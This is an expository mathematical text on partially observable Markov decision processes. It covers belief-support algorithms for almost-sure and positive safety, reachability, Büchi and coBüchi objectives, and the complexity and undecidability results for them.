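This holds from every pair on the list, so if the agent has not arrived after $m$ steps, its chance of arriving in the next $m$ is again at least $p$. The probability that it has not arrived after $km$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. For the original probe, $m=1$, $\eta = 1/2$ and $|A|=3$, so the bound gives a chance of at least 1/6 per round. The actual chance is 1/4 because the station never sends the pulse.

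For the converse, let $V$ be the set of all supports from which some strategy wins almost surely. We claim that the algorithm never deletes a member of $V$. Suppose it has deleted none so far, and take a strategy that wins almost surely from some support $B$ in $V$. This strategy never plays an action that might lead outside $V$, because the agent would then reach, with positive probability, a support from which no strategy wins almost surely. All its actions therefore keep the support in $V$, and the algorithm allows them because every member of $V$ is still on the list.

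Suppose that some state $s$ in $B$ has no mark. By step 3, no allowed action leads from an unmarked pair to a marked one. A system that starts in $s$ therefore passes only through unmarked pairs and never reaches the target, since every target state has a mark. But the system is in $s$ with positive probability, so the strategy does not win almost surely, which is a contradiction. So every state in $B$ has a mark, and the algorithm keeps $B$.

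This argument covers every strategy, including those with unlimited memory, so if any strategy wins almost surely, random play based only on the current support does too. The algorithm doesn't use the sizes of the probabilities, so the answer for the probe would be the same if each call worked one time in a million.

An agent that reaches the goal with probability one can still take a very long time to get there. Chatterjee and colleagues gave an example in 2009 that again uses loops of prime length, but with a single observation for all states. The agent starts in a random loop and has two actions. One moves it to the next position. The other takes it to the goal from the last position of its loop and makes the goal unreachable from any other position. The agent cannot tell which loop it is in, so it must wait until it would be at the last position whichever loop it started in. With the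 first ten primes as lengths, this first happens after 6,469,693,230 moves, and the agent needs at least that many memory values, for the same reason as in the safety version.

### From games to POMDPs

Chatterjee and colleagues introduced the method in their 2007 paper for the harder problem of games against an opponent who sees everything. Their algorithm marks a pair only if some allowed action leads to marked pairs whatever the opponent does. In the two-state chain, the opponent could keep the system at the start forever, so the agent would lose.

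This example shows why the agent has to randomise. In each round, the opponent moves the system to one of two states that look the same to the agent, and the agent picks one of two actions. The right action for that state leads to the target, and the wrong one leads to another round. If the agent's strategy is deterministic, an opponent who knows it in advance can always choose the state in which it fails. If the agent instead picks each action with probability one half, it has a one-half chance of reaching the target in every round, so it eventually gets there with probability one.

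A POMDP has no opponent who could anticipate the agent's moves in this way, so a deterministic strategy with exponential memory is enough. The station could alternate between the two channels. After 20 rounds, a probe equally likely to be on either channel would still be asleep with probability 1/1,024, compared with about 1/315 if the station chose channels at random. To alternate, the station has to remember which channel it called last, which isn't part of the support. Choosing at random is easier to analyse because it requires only the support.

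*On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2008) gave a decision algorithm for almost-sure reachability and almost-sure Büchi objectives in POMDPs. The paper studies automata that read an infinite word and move at random. Such an automaton is a POMDP without informative observations, and the word is the agent's sequence of actions. The version with marked pairs above follows a 2013 account by Chatterjee and colleagues, who proved it for strategies that depend only on the current support.

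The running time is at most quadratic in the size of the model built from supports, because each pass takes roughly linear time and there may be as many passes as supports. A POMDP with $n$ states has up to $n2^{n-1}$ pairs of a state and a support containing it, or 10,485,760 for 20 states. The winning supports are again downward-closed, so an algorithm can shorten the list by storing only the maximal ones, which form an antichain. SAT encodings avoid building the list.

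### Visiting a target infinitely often

A Büchi objective requires the agent to visit the target infinitely often, so the target must keep its own transitions and can no longer be absorbing. The algorithm also changes in step 2, where it marks a target state only if the support has at least one allowed action, because the agent must be able to continue after the visit.

The proof is then almost the same as before. The agent never leaves the final list. From every pair on it, including one just reached by visiting the target, the agent visits the target again within $m+1$ steps with probability at least $(\eta/|A|)^{m+1}$, so with probability one it visits the target infinitely often. Conversely, a system that starts from an unmarked pair can never reach a marked target under allowed actions.

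Suppose the original probe, without the deep sleep, takes one measurement when it wakes and then goes back to sleep, listening on a random channel. The objective is to obtain infinitely many measurements. A station that keeps calling on random channels achieves this with probability one, although it never receives confirmation of any measurement. The probe takes four rounds on average to wake and stays awake for one, so in the long run it is awake in one round out of five.

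If the probe now has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking after each measurement, the station can still obtain at least one measurement almost surely, because reachability doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. It can no longer obtain infinitely many, because a probe that keeps taking measurements eventually breaks with probability one. The Büchi algorithm detects this in two passes. The first deletes the supports that contain the broken state. In the second, a support in which the probe might be awake has no allowed action, because every action there could leave the probe broken. The algorithm therefore marks no target state, so it cannot mark anything else and deletes all the remaining supports.

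The 2007 paper left the corresponding question for coBüchi objectives open. A year later, Baier and colleagues proved that it is undecidable even for POMDPs.

### Hiding a Turing machine's tape

Almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. The proof of hardness turns an alternating Turing machine into a POMDP. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a finite set of control states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In an *alternating* machine, two players take turns choosing which rule the machine applies next. The machine accepts its input if one designated player can force it to reach an accepting state. Deciding whether such a machine accepts is EXPTIME-complete when the length of its tape is limited to a polynomial in the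 length of the input.

Chatterjee and colleagues described the construction in detail for games in 2007. The agent plays the side that wants the machine to accept, and it sees the control state, the head position and the rules the opponent chooses. But the system's state cannot store the whole tape, because the POMDP may have only polynomially many states. A tape with 100 cells and three symbols has $3^{100}$ possible contents, about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

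Instead, the hidden part of the state stores the number of one cell and the symbol it contains, which takes only $100 \times 3 = 300$ combinations. The opponent picks the cell at the start and never reveals it. From then on, a round works as follows:

1. The agent announces the rule it wants to apply. This includes a claim about which symbol is under the head.
2. It also announces which symbol is in the next cell that the head will visit, because the opponent's choice of rule depends on it.
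3. If either claim concerns the hidden cell and is wrong, the system moves to a sink from which the agent can never win.
4. If the machine writes to the hidden cell, the system updates the stored symbol.
5. The opponent chooses the next rule, and the agent sees the choice.

An honest agent can always make correct claims, because it knows the input and has seen every rule since the start. If an agent lies about a cell, that cell might be the hidden one, so the only way to win almost surely is to simulate the machine faithfully. During honest play, the agent's support contains 100 states, one for each cell that might be hidden, and together these states give the contents of the whole tape. A small POMDP can therefore have exponentially many relevant supports.

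In their 2009 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues turned the game into a POMDP by replacing each of the opponent's choices with a uniform random choice. This can change the answer, as it does for the two-state chain. They avoid the problem by adding a clock to the machine. If the machine runs for more steps than it has configurations, it must have repeated a configuration, so it can stop and reject. The number of configurations is exponential, but a counter that can reach it fits on a tape of polynomial length. For a machine with 100 tape cells, three symbols and 20 control states, 170 bits are enough.

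With the clock in place, the random choices give the same answer as the opponent:

- If the agent has a strategy that wins against every opponent, it also wins against chance, because every run that chance can produce is one that some opponent could have produced.
- If it has no such strategy, then for every strategy of the agent some opponent has a positive probability of making it lose within a bounded number of steps. Chance makes the same finite sequence of choices with positive probability, so the agent loses with positive probability.

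The lower bound on this probability is $\eta'(1/|L|)^{2^{|L|}}$, where $|L|$ is the number of states and $\eta'$ is the probability that the agent loses against that opponent. For any sizeable POMDP this bound is too small to matter in practice, but it is enough to change the answer from "yes" to "no". The hardness result concerns success with probability exactly one, so an agent that succeeds with high probability on these POMDPs might not need to solve the machine's problem.

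The agent can see when the machine accepts, so the hardness does not come from unannounced arrival, which made the simple test on supports fail. The hardness result also applies to Büchi objectives, because the system can stay in the accepting state forever.

### When there are no observations at all

The construction relies on the agent seeing which rules the opponent chooses. If every state gives the same observation, the problem becomes easier. Chatterjee and colleagues note that for probabilistic automata on finite words, the almost-sure problem is PSPACE-complete. This problem is to decide whether some finite sequence of actions brings the system into an accepting state with probability one. It differs slightly from almost-sure reachability. In the two-state chain, the system reaches the target almost surely, but no finite sequence of actions brings it there with probability one.

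Almost-sure reachability without observations is also PSPACE-complete. To prove hardness, we add a "submit" action to the automaton that leads from accepting states to a goal and from all other states to a sink. The agent can then reach the goal almost surely only if, after some finite sequence of actions, submitting is certain to lead to the goal.

For the upper bound, suppose a strategy wins almost surely. Without observations, a randomised strategy only picks a sequence of actions at random, so some fixed sequence also wins almost surely. This sequence produces a series of supports, and some support $B$ occurs infinitely often. From any occurrence of $B$, each state in $B$ must have a positive chance of eventually reaching the target. Because the target is absorbing, there is a later occurrence of $B$ by which each of these states has a positive chance of having reached it. Once the support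 is $B$, the agent can win almost surely by forever repeating the actions between these two occurrences.

A nondeterministic machine can therefore guess the actions one at a time, first up to $B$ and then once around the cycle. During the cycle it only has to track, for each state in $B$, the set of states that the system could have reached from it. This takes about $n^2$ bits for $n$ states, even if the cycle is exponentially long. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, which contains every problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in polynomial space.

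## Keeping a positive chance of safety when belief supports look hopeless

Belief supports are enough to decide the almost-sure questions about safety, reachability and Büchi objectives, but for positive winning they can give the wrong answer even when the agent has no choices to make. Chatterjee and colleagues showed this in 2009 with a chain of four states, which can model a machine with a new bearing. The states are start, sound, cracked and broken. The first three give the same observation, broken gives a different one, and the objective is to avoid broken. The bearing is sound or cracked, here with equal probability. A sound bearing lasts forever, while a cracked one breaks with probability one half in each period.

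A cracked bearing eventually breaks with probability 1, so the probability of staying safe forever is 1/2, the probability that the bearing is sound. In the belief-support MDP, the probability of staying safe forever is 0. The only move from {start} leads to {sound, cracked}. From there, each step stays or moves to {broken} with probability 1/2 each, so the MDP eventually reaches {broken} with probability 1.

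| Period | Belief in a sound bearing if nothing has broken | Chance of no break so far | Same chance in the belief-support MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.563 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.501 | 0.002 |

Each quiet period is evidence that the bearing is sound. The chance of a break in the next period therefore falls from 1/4 to 1/6 to 1/10 and so on, fast enough for half of all machines to survive. The support {sound, cracked} does not record this evidence, so the MDP has the same chance of a break in every period, as if someone kept fitting a new random bearing. Other probabilities would not help, because any fixed positive chance of a break leads to a break eventually.

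Belly and colleagues give a similar example with one action. They also prove that if some strategy in the belief-support MDP has a positive chance of avoiding a set of supports forever, some strategy in the POMDP does too. But the POMDP may have such a strategy even when the belief-support MDP has none.

### Betting on one safe state

The agent has a positive chance of staying safe forever exactly when the system can reach, through safe states only, some *state* $t$ from which the agent could stay safe almost surely if it knew the system was in $t$. The belief-support MDP shows this chance only if the agent can reach a *support* from which it can stay safe. In the bearing example, {sound} is such a support, but the agent never reaches it because it can never rule out a crack.

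If there is such a state $t$, the agent can play the actions along a path to $t$, whatever it observes on the way, and then act as if its support were $\{t\}$. Let $\eta$ again be the smallest positive product of a transition probability and an observation probability. If the path has $m$ steps, the system follows it with probability at least $\eta^m$, and in that case the agent stays safe on every possible continuation. If the system is not in $t$ after these steps, later observations may contradict the assumed support. The agent can then play any action, since the guarantee applies only when the system reaches $t$.

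*Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (Gripon and Serre, 2009) gives an example in which the agent has to guess which state it is in. From the start, the system may reach either of two safe states that look the same as the start, but no single strategy is safe from both. The agent picks its first action at random and then plays as if it were in the first of the two states. With probability 1/4 this guess is right, and the agent stays safe forever.

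### Why every other strategy fails

If the system can reach no such state, every strategy fails with probability one. To see this, take any safe state $s$ that the system can reach through safe states. The support $\{s\}$ is outside the winning region, so the safety algorithm deleted it in some pass. From a support deleted in pass $j$, every strategy has a positive chance of failing within $j$ steps. Each pass before the last deletes at least one support, so at most

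$$n = 2^{|L|}-1$$

passes delete anything, where $|L|$ is the number of states. A deterministic strategy that starts in $s$ can therefore fail within $n$ steps. The run on which it fails has at most $n$ random steps, each with probability at least $\eta$, so its probability is at least $\eta^n$. A randomised strategy is a random mixture of deterministic ones, so it has the same bound.

This holds for every strategy from $s$, including one that knows the state. If the agent survives the first $n$ steps, the system is in another safe state to which the same bound applies. The probability of surviving $k$ blocks of $n$ steps is therefore at most

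$$(1-\eta^n)^k,$$

which tends to zero as $k$ grows.

Chatterjee and colleagues take $n$ to be the number of states, which is too small. The prime-length loops from the safety problem give a counterexample when their lengths are three and five and the agent has no exit action. This POMDP has ten states, none of them almost surely safe. Yet an agent that leaves the start and counts its steps is certain to survive its first 15 moves, so its chance of failing within ten is zero. Belly and colleagues prove the bound for $2^{|L|}-1$ steps, and Gripon and Serre use $2^{|L|}$. The result still holds because the argument works for any sufficiently large fixed $n$.

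The bound is too loose to predict when an agent will fail. A cracked bearing has less than a 1% chance of surviving seven periods. With four states, $n$ is 15 and $\eta$ is 1/2, so the formula guarantees a chance that low only after about 2.3 million periods.

### The algorithms for safety and coBüchi

Chatterjee and colleagues turn the test into an algorithm for positive safety with three steps:

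1. Compute the winning region for almost-sure safety by deleting supports until nothing changes.
2. Collect every state that belongs to a surviving support. The region is downward-closed, so the agent can stay safe from each of these states if it knows where it is.
3. Search for a path from the start to a collected state that uses only safe states.

For the bearing, the first step deletes every support except {sound}, and the third step finds the path from start to sound. If the starting state is random, a path from one possible starting state is enough.

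The first step takes exponential time and the other two take polynomial time in the size of the POMDP, so the problem is in EXPTIME. Gripon and Serre proved this earlier with a larger model, whose states pair a state of the system with a support. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the pairs are unnecessary, so the first step can use antichains and the last step is an ordinary graph search.

For a coBüchi objective, the path in the third step may also pass through bad states, because visiting them finitely often is allowed. If a robot mower has to cross a flower bed to get from its shed to the lawn, it has no chance of permanent safety. It still has a positive chance of meeting the coBüchi objective if it can reach a place from which it can avoid the bed forever. Chatterjee and colleagues stated in 2013 that positive winning for coBüchi coincides with positive reachability of the almost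 surely safe states.

The proof that no other strategy works changes only slightly. If the system cannot reach an almost surely safe state, then in every block of $n$ steps it visits a bad state with probability at least $\eta^n$, whatever happened before. It therefore visits bad states in infinitely many blocks with probability one, so every strategy fails.

The belief-support MDP can be even less accurate when states are visited repeatedly. If a crew replaces each broken bearing with a new random one, the machine eventually gets a sound bearing with probability one. It breaks down once on average and meets the coBüchi objective almost surely. In the belief-support MDP, it breaks down infinitely often with probability one. The algorithm above correctly finds that the objective has a positive chance of being met, but not that this chance is 1.

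Both positive questions are also EXPTIME-hard. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this by changing the POMDP in which an agent simulates an alternating Turing machine on a tape of limited length. They make the rejecting state the bad state and return the system to the start whenever the machine accepts. If the agent has a strategy that always makes the machine accept, the agent can repeat that strategy forever without reaching the bad state. Otherwise, each simulation ends in the bad state with at least some fixed positive probability, so the agent eventually fails with probability 1. Without the return to the start, an agent could survive a single simulation by luck, and the answer would be "yes" for machines that don't accept. The system can't leave the rejecting state, so safety and coBüchi are the same objective in this POMDP.

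A bet is not enough when the objective concerns what the agent knows, such as a robot always knowing which floor it is on. Acting as if its support were $\{t\}$ does not remove the agent's actual uncertainty. Belly and colleagues solve this version with a game whose positions contain two supports, the agent's real one and a smaller one that follows from the bet. The agent must keep the real support acceptable as long as the observations fit the bet. The algorithm still takes exponential time, but the game can be much larger, since 20 states can produce about 3.5 billion pairs, compared with about a million supports.

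### Reaching a target by luck

The algorithm's last step runs the graph search that decides positive reachability, restricted to safe states. If a path of $m$ steps leads to the target, a memoryless agent that chooses uniformly among all $|A|$ actions follows it with probability at least $(\eta/|A|)^m$.

Positive winning is a weak guarantee, as a keypad lock illustrates. The lock has ten keys and a six-digit code, gives no feedback, and jams permanently at the first wrong key. An agent that presses keys at random wins positively because it has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the lock. An agent that knows the code and remembers how many digits it has entered opens the lock for certain. A deterministic agent without memory can only press the same key repeatedly, so it fails unless all six digits are equal. Chatterjee and colleagues use POMDPs of this kind, with one correct sequence of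 actions, to show that a deterministic strategy may need memory proportional to the number of states.

### What a positive guarantee is worth

In verification, a negative answer about positive safety is often the useful one, because it proves that every strategy reaches a bad state with probability one, no matter how much memory or randomness it uses. This is a strong conclusion when the strategies belong to an opponent, such as a scheduler whose objective is to keep one process waiting forever. If the scheduler has no positive chance of doing so, the process gets its turn with probability one under every scheduler with the same information.

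Gripon and Serre use this idea to analyse games in which neither player sees the whole state. They fix the first player's strategy, so the second player faces a POMDP. This strategy reaches its target almost surely, whatever the second player does, exactly when the second player has no strategy with a positive chance of avoiding the target forever.

We can't tell from a negative answer when failure will come. If even a sound bearing had a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking in each period, the chance of permanent safety would be zero. With one period per second, such a bearing would still last more than 30,000 years on average.

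A positive answer guarantees almost nothing about a deployed agent. The answer for the machine would still be positive if only one new bearing in a billion were sound. It also means only that *some* strategy has a positive chance, and the deployed agent may be using another. Checking at every step that a positive chance remains does not solve this problem. For example, suppose an agent can either stop, which is safe forever, or gamble, which kills it with probability one half and otherwise lets it choose again. Before every gamble it has a positive chance of permanent safety, because it could survive the gamble and then stop, but if it always gambles, it dies with probability one.

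To be useful for deployment, the guarantee needs a specific probability, but Chatterjee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no general algorithm can even approximate the best achievable probability in a POMDP. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) still obtains lower bounds for objectives in linear temporal logic, which it translates into Büchi objectives. If the agent's support contains a smaller support from which it could win almost surely, the probability its belief assigns to that smaller support is a lower bound on its probability of winning. In the paper's first test, a planner steers the agent to a belief that assigns probability 0.8 to a state from which it can win almost surely, so its probability of winning is at least 0.8.

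The agent cannot add up the probabilities of all winning states, because different states may require different actions. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, two states are winning if the agent plays one action and a third is winning if it plays another. The bound is therefore the larger of the total belief in the first two states and the belief in the third.

Acting before making the bet can raise the bound. In another of their examples, the belief in the winning state is 0.1, and one more action raises it to 0.73 by moving the system into that state. Waiting for evidence does not improve the chance calculated at the start. In the bearing example, the belief in a sound bearing rises from 0.5 to 0.8 by the third period, but only 62.5% of machines last that long, so that chance is still 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

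Positive safety and positive coBüchi are decidable, though positive Büchi is not, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they say that almost-sure success is the only property that can be certified. Their planner also cannot replace a proof that no strategy has a positive chance of success. On a 120-by-120 grid, they report a probability of 0.000 for reaching a goal without hitting a trap, and 0.058 for visiting the same goal infinitely often without hitting a trap. Every run that achieves the second also achieves the first, so the zero shows only that the planner failed to find a good strategy. They attribute the mismatch to the first task's larger model, which has 43,200 states compared with 28,800 and needs more simulations and a deeper search.

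## A repeated gamble that makes Büchi and coBüchi questions undecidable

An algorithm can decide whether an agent has a positive chance of reaching a target once, or of avoiding bad states forever, but no algorithm can decide whether it has a positive chance of reaching a target infinitely often. A four-state machine shows where the difficulty comes from.

The machine glues joints one at a time, clamping each one fresh. At each step, the agent either waits or releases the clamp. If it waits, glue that is still fresh or wet sets with probability one half. If it releases the clamp after the glue has set, the joint holds and the machine clamps a fresh one. If it releases the clamp before then, the joint falls apart and jams the machine permanently. The four states (fresh, wet, set and jammed) all give the same observation. The target is the fresh state, so the Büchi objective is to glue infinitely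 many joints.

After $k$ steps of waiting, the glue is still wet with probability $2^{-k}$. The agent can therefore make the risk of each release as small as it likes, but never zero, and it has to take this gamble infinitely often.

### Waiting one step longer each time

Suppose one agent always waits ten steps before it releases the clamp. Another waits one step for the first joint, two for the second, three for the third and so on. Their chances of having avoided a jam are:

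| Joints | Ten steps each time | One step longer each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.289 |
| 100 | 0.907 | 0.289 |
| 1,000 | 0.376 | 0.289 |
| 10,000 | 0.00006 | 0.289 |

The agent with the fixed wait is ahead for the first 1,271 joints, but its chance of success tends to zero. The other agent takes nearly all its risk on the first few joints, and it goes on forever with probability

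$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-k}\right) \approx 0.289.$$

An infinite product of this kind is positive exactly when no failure probability is 1 and the failure probabilities have a finite sum. Here the sum is 1, so the product is positive. With a fixed wait, each joint adds 1/1,024 to the sum, so the sum is infinite and the product is zero.

No agent can win almost surely, because the first release fails with positive probability. But an agent can bring its chance of success as close to 1 as desired by starting with a longer wait, so the objective is limit-sure. For example, an agent that waits ten steps for the first joint and then one step longer each time succeeds forever with probability 0.998.

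The waits don't have to grow this fast. An agent that waits $10 + 2\log_2 i$ steps, rounded up, for joint $i$ also succeeds forever with probability at least 0.998, and it waits only 50 steps for the millionth joint. But an agent that waited 50 steps every time would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a jam in its first million joints. The difference between the two plans matters only because the objective concerns an infinite run.

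### Why finite memory and belief supports fail

A deterministic agent with $m$ memory values can't wait more than $m$ steps and then release the clamp, because without informative observations its memory must repeat a value by then, and it would wait forever. Each release therefore fails with probability at least $2^{-m}$, and the machine jams with probability one unless the agent stops releasing the clamp.

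Randomising doesn't help an agent with finite memory. If it begins a joint in a memory value from which it might ever release the clamp, it has a positive probability of doing so within $m$ steps, when the glue may still be wet. Since there are only finitely many memory values, the chance of a jam from any such value is at least some constant $c > 0$. The probability of completing $n$ joints is then at most $(1-c)^n$, which tends to zero.

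Using the belief support as memory works no better. From the second joint on, both plans in the table take the agent through the same supports: {fresh, jammed} at the start of a joint, {wet, set, jammed} during the wait, and {fresh, jammed} again after the release. If the agent's choice depends only on the support, it releases the clamp with the same probability after one step of waiting as after a hundred. An algorithm that uses only supports cannot distinguish a plan that succeeds with probability 0.289 from one that fails almost surely.

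### Automata that read infinite words

The gluing machine is a probabilistic Büchi automaton, a model that Baier and Größer introduced in *Recognizing ω-regular Languages with Probabilistic Automata* (2005). Such an automaton reads an infinite word, which here is the agent's sequence of actions. It accepts the word if it has a positive probability of visiting an accepting state infinitely often. Deciding whether the automaton accepts any word, known as the emptiness problem, is the same as deciding positive Büchi for a POMDP without observations.

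In 2008 Baier and colleagues studied a version of the gamble in which each wait fails with some probability $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Write $a$ for a wait and $b$ for a release. Their automaton accepts exactly the words

$$a^{k_1}b\,a^{k_2}b\,a^{k_3}b\ldots \quad\text{with}\quad \prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\lambda^{k_i}\right)>0.$$

No Büchi automaton without probabilities accepts exactly this set. As Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan recall in *Power of Randomization in Automata on Infinite Strings* (2011), an ordinary Büchi automaton that accepts any word also accepts one that ends by repeating a finite block forever. A program can therefore test an ordinary automaton for emptiness by searching its graph for a loop. This test fails for the gluing problem because such a word has bounded waits, so the machine jams almost surely and the automaton does not accept the word.

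### From finite words to a repeated gamble

The undecidability proof replaces the waiting with something much harder to plan, using probabilistic automata on finite words, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton accepts a word if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole word. Its value is the least upper bound of the acceptance probabilities over all words. The value-1 problem is to decide whether this bound is 1, meaning that there are words accepted with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Fijalkow (2014), in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?*, credits Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj with proving in 2010 that no algorithm solves it.

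The reduction turns any such automaton into a POMDP in which all states look the same. The agent's actions are the automaton's letters plus one extra action, "commit". Committing from an accepting state leads to the target, a copy of the initial state that behaves the same way. Committing from any other state leads to a permanent jam. The agent feeds the automaton a word, commits, feeds it another word, and so on. The gluing machine is the case in which the automaton has only one letter, "wait", and accepts when the glue has set.

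The agent has a positive chance of visiting the target infinitely often exactly when the automaton has value 1.

Suppose first that the value is 1. For every $k$ there is then a word $w_k$ that the automaton accepts with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$. The agent plays $w_1$, commits, plays $w_2$, commits, and continues in this way. Each successful commitment returns the system to a state that behaves like the initial one, so all commitments succeed with probability at least

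$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-k}\right)>0.$$

Now suppose the value is $v<1$. Each commitment succeeds with probability at most $v$, whatever word the agent plays before it. The agent therefore makes $n$ successful commitments with probability at most $v^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the probability of infinitely many visits is zero. The same bound holds if the agent picks its words at random, because it holds for every sequence the agent might pick and hence for the average.

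An algorithm for positive Büchi would thus solve the value-1 problem, which is undecidable. Fijalkow credits this short reduction to a 2012 article by Baier, Bertrand and Größer. He also describes a harder reduction in the other direction, from the emptiness problem for probabilistic Büchi automata to the value-1 problem. It produces an automaton of exponential size.

The proof also works if the target is visible, so that the agent sees the outcome of every commitment. The agent would learn of a jam too late for the information to help. Before a jam, it would have seen only successes, so it would choose its next word with no more information than when the target is hidden.

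### A race between two small probabilities

The value-1 problem is itself undecidable because of a kind of race, which takes five states: start, left, right, won and lost. Won is the only accepting state, and the system never leaves won or lost. There are two letters:

- The letter $b$ moves the system from start to left or right, with probability one half each. It also moves the system from left to won and from right to lost.
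- The letter $a$ keeps the system in left with probability $x$ and in right with probability $1-x$. Otherwise it sends the system back to start, where $a$ has no effect.

Consider a word that begins with $b$ and then repeats the block $a^n b$ many times. In each block, an undecided race ends in won with probability $x^n/2$ and in lost with probability $(1-x)^n/2$. Otherwise it is run again. With enough blocks, the acceptance probability comes as close as desired to

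$$\frac{x^n}{x^n+(1-x)^n}.$$

If $x$ is 0.6, this is 0.983 for $n=10$ and 0.9997 for $n=20$. For any $x$ above one half, it tends to 1 as $n$ grows, so the automaton has value 1. If $x$ is one half or less, each block, whatever its length, is at least as likely to end in lost as in won, so no word is accepted with probability above one half.

The undecidability proof replaces each letter $a$ with a whole word for a second automaton. The system survives on the left side if the second automaton accepts the word, and on the right side if it rejects the word. If some word is accepted with probability above one half, repeating it has the same effect as repeating $a$ with $x$ above one half, so the combined automaton has value 1. If there is no such word, the system is never more likely to survive on the left than on the right, and the value is at most one half. An algorithm for the value-1 problem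 would therefore decide whether a given probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability above one half, which has been known to be undecidable since the early 1970s.

Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011), in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata*, prove that the value 1 problem remains undecidable even for probabilistic automata with only one random transition.

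### When the exact probabilities matter

The race also shows that the answer to a positive Büchi question can depend on exact probabilities. In the repeated gamble built from the five-state race, the agent commits after each word. If $x$ is 0.51, the agent has a positive chance of succeeding forever. If $x$ is 0.5, each commitment fails with probability at least one half, so an agent that keeps committing almost surely jams the system. The possible transitions are the same in both cases, so qualitative analysis of this objective is not robust to errors in the transition probabilities, even errors that never turn a zero into a positive number. The 2013 argument by Chatterjee and colleagues for such robustness therefore fails for this objective.

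At $x=0.51$, the agent needs a word with $n=115$ and nearly $10^{35}$ blocks to win a single race with probability 0.99. A designer could not tell 0.51 from 0.5 by watching any real system play such long words, yet the two models have opposite answers.

Baier and colleagues had already found that exact probabilities matter for a fixed plan. In the gluing problem, let the agent wait one step for each of the first two joints, two steps for each of the next four, three steps for each of the next eight, and so on. If the glue stays wet with probability $\lambda$ per step, the expected number of failures, counted as if the machine never jammed, is

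$$2\lambda + 4\lambda^2 + 8\lambda^3 + \cdots$$

At $\lambda=0.4$ the sum is 4, and the plan succeeds forever with probability about 0.014. At $\lambda=0.5$ every term is 1, so the sum is infinite and the plan fails almost surely. This difference alone does not change the answer to the Büchi question, because waits that grow by one step each time work for every $\lambda$ below 1. They called the dependence on $\lambda$ surprising because exact probabilities never matter for qualitative questions in fully observed models.

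Their original undecidability proof, which came two years before the result on the value-1 problem, uses this plan. It starts from a problem that Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon had shown undecidable. The input is a number $\varepsilon$ below one half and a probabilistic automaton that is promised either to accept some word with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ or to accept every word with probability below $\varepsilon$. The task is to decide which case holds.

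The agent again plays in rounds, but in each round it feeds the automaton several words and succeeds if the automaton accepts at least one of them. With enough words per round, it could succeed forever even if every word had a poor chance. A second probabilistic Büchi automaton therefore limits how fast the rounds may grow. If round $i$ has $k_i$ words, it accepts only if

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{k_i}\right)=0.$$

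The agent wins only if both automata accept. If every word is accepted with probability below $\varepsilon$, a round with $k$ words fails with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and any plan that the second automaton permits fails almost surely. If some word is accepted with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agent can use that word every time, and a round with $k$ words fails with probability below $\varepsilon^k$. A schedule of two rounds with one word, four with two words, eight with three words and so on satisfies both conditions, because $\varepsilon$ is below one half and $1-\varepsilon$ is above it. Baier and colleagues finish the proof by combining the two probabilistic Büchi automata into one that accepts exactly the words accepted by both.

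The answer to a positive Büchi question can depend on exact probabilities, but the problem is undecidable even for models whose answer does not. *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (2017) shows this using "numberless" automata, which specify the possible transitions but not their probabilities. In some of these automata the agent has a positive chance of success for every choice of probabilities, and in others it has no chance for any choice. No algorithm that always stops can tell these two groups apart, even if any answer is allowed for automata in neither group.

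### Almost-sure coBüchi

For coBüchi objectives, the undecidable question is whether the agent can visit the bad states only finitely often with probability *one*. Without observations, the Büchi and coBüchi objectives are complementary under any fixed sequence of actions. Each run visits a given set of states either infinitely often or only finitely often, so the probabilities of these two events add up to one. The sequence therefore satisfies the coBüchi objective with probability one exactly when it satisfies the Büchi objective for the same set with probability zero.

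This does not yet finish the proof. Positive Büchi is the problem of deciding whether a probabilistic Büchi automaton accepts some word. Almost-sure coBüchi is the problem of deciding whether it rejects some word, which is the negation of the universality problem, where the question is whether the automaton accepts every word.

Baier and colleagues connect the two problems by complementing an automaton. Given a probabilistic Büchi automaton, they construct another that accepts exactly the words the original rejects. The original accepts some word if and only if the new one rejects some word, or equivalently, if some sequence of actions wins almost surely for coBüchi in the new one. An algorithm for almost-sure coBüchi would therefore decide positive Büchi too. *Alternating Tree Automata with Qualitative Semantics* (2020) later summarizes the argument in the same way, as a reduction from the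 universality problem.

Complementing is the hard part, because an automaton may accept a word with probability 0.289, say, and swapping success and failure would turn this into 0.711, which also counts as accepting. The construction first makes every acceptance probability 0 or 1 by following several sample runs of the original automaton at once, at most one per state. It merges runs that meet and starts new ones when the original could be in an accepting state. In the gluing problem with growing waits, a run that starts with the first joint succeeds forever with probability only 0.289, but one that starts with the tenth does so with probability 0.998. With probability one, some run eventually succeeds forever. Swapping the acceptance condition then gives the complement, and a final conversion turns the result back into a Büchi automaton. The new automaton can be exponentially larger than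 the original, which doesn't matter for undecidability.

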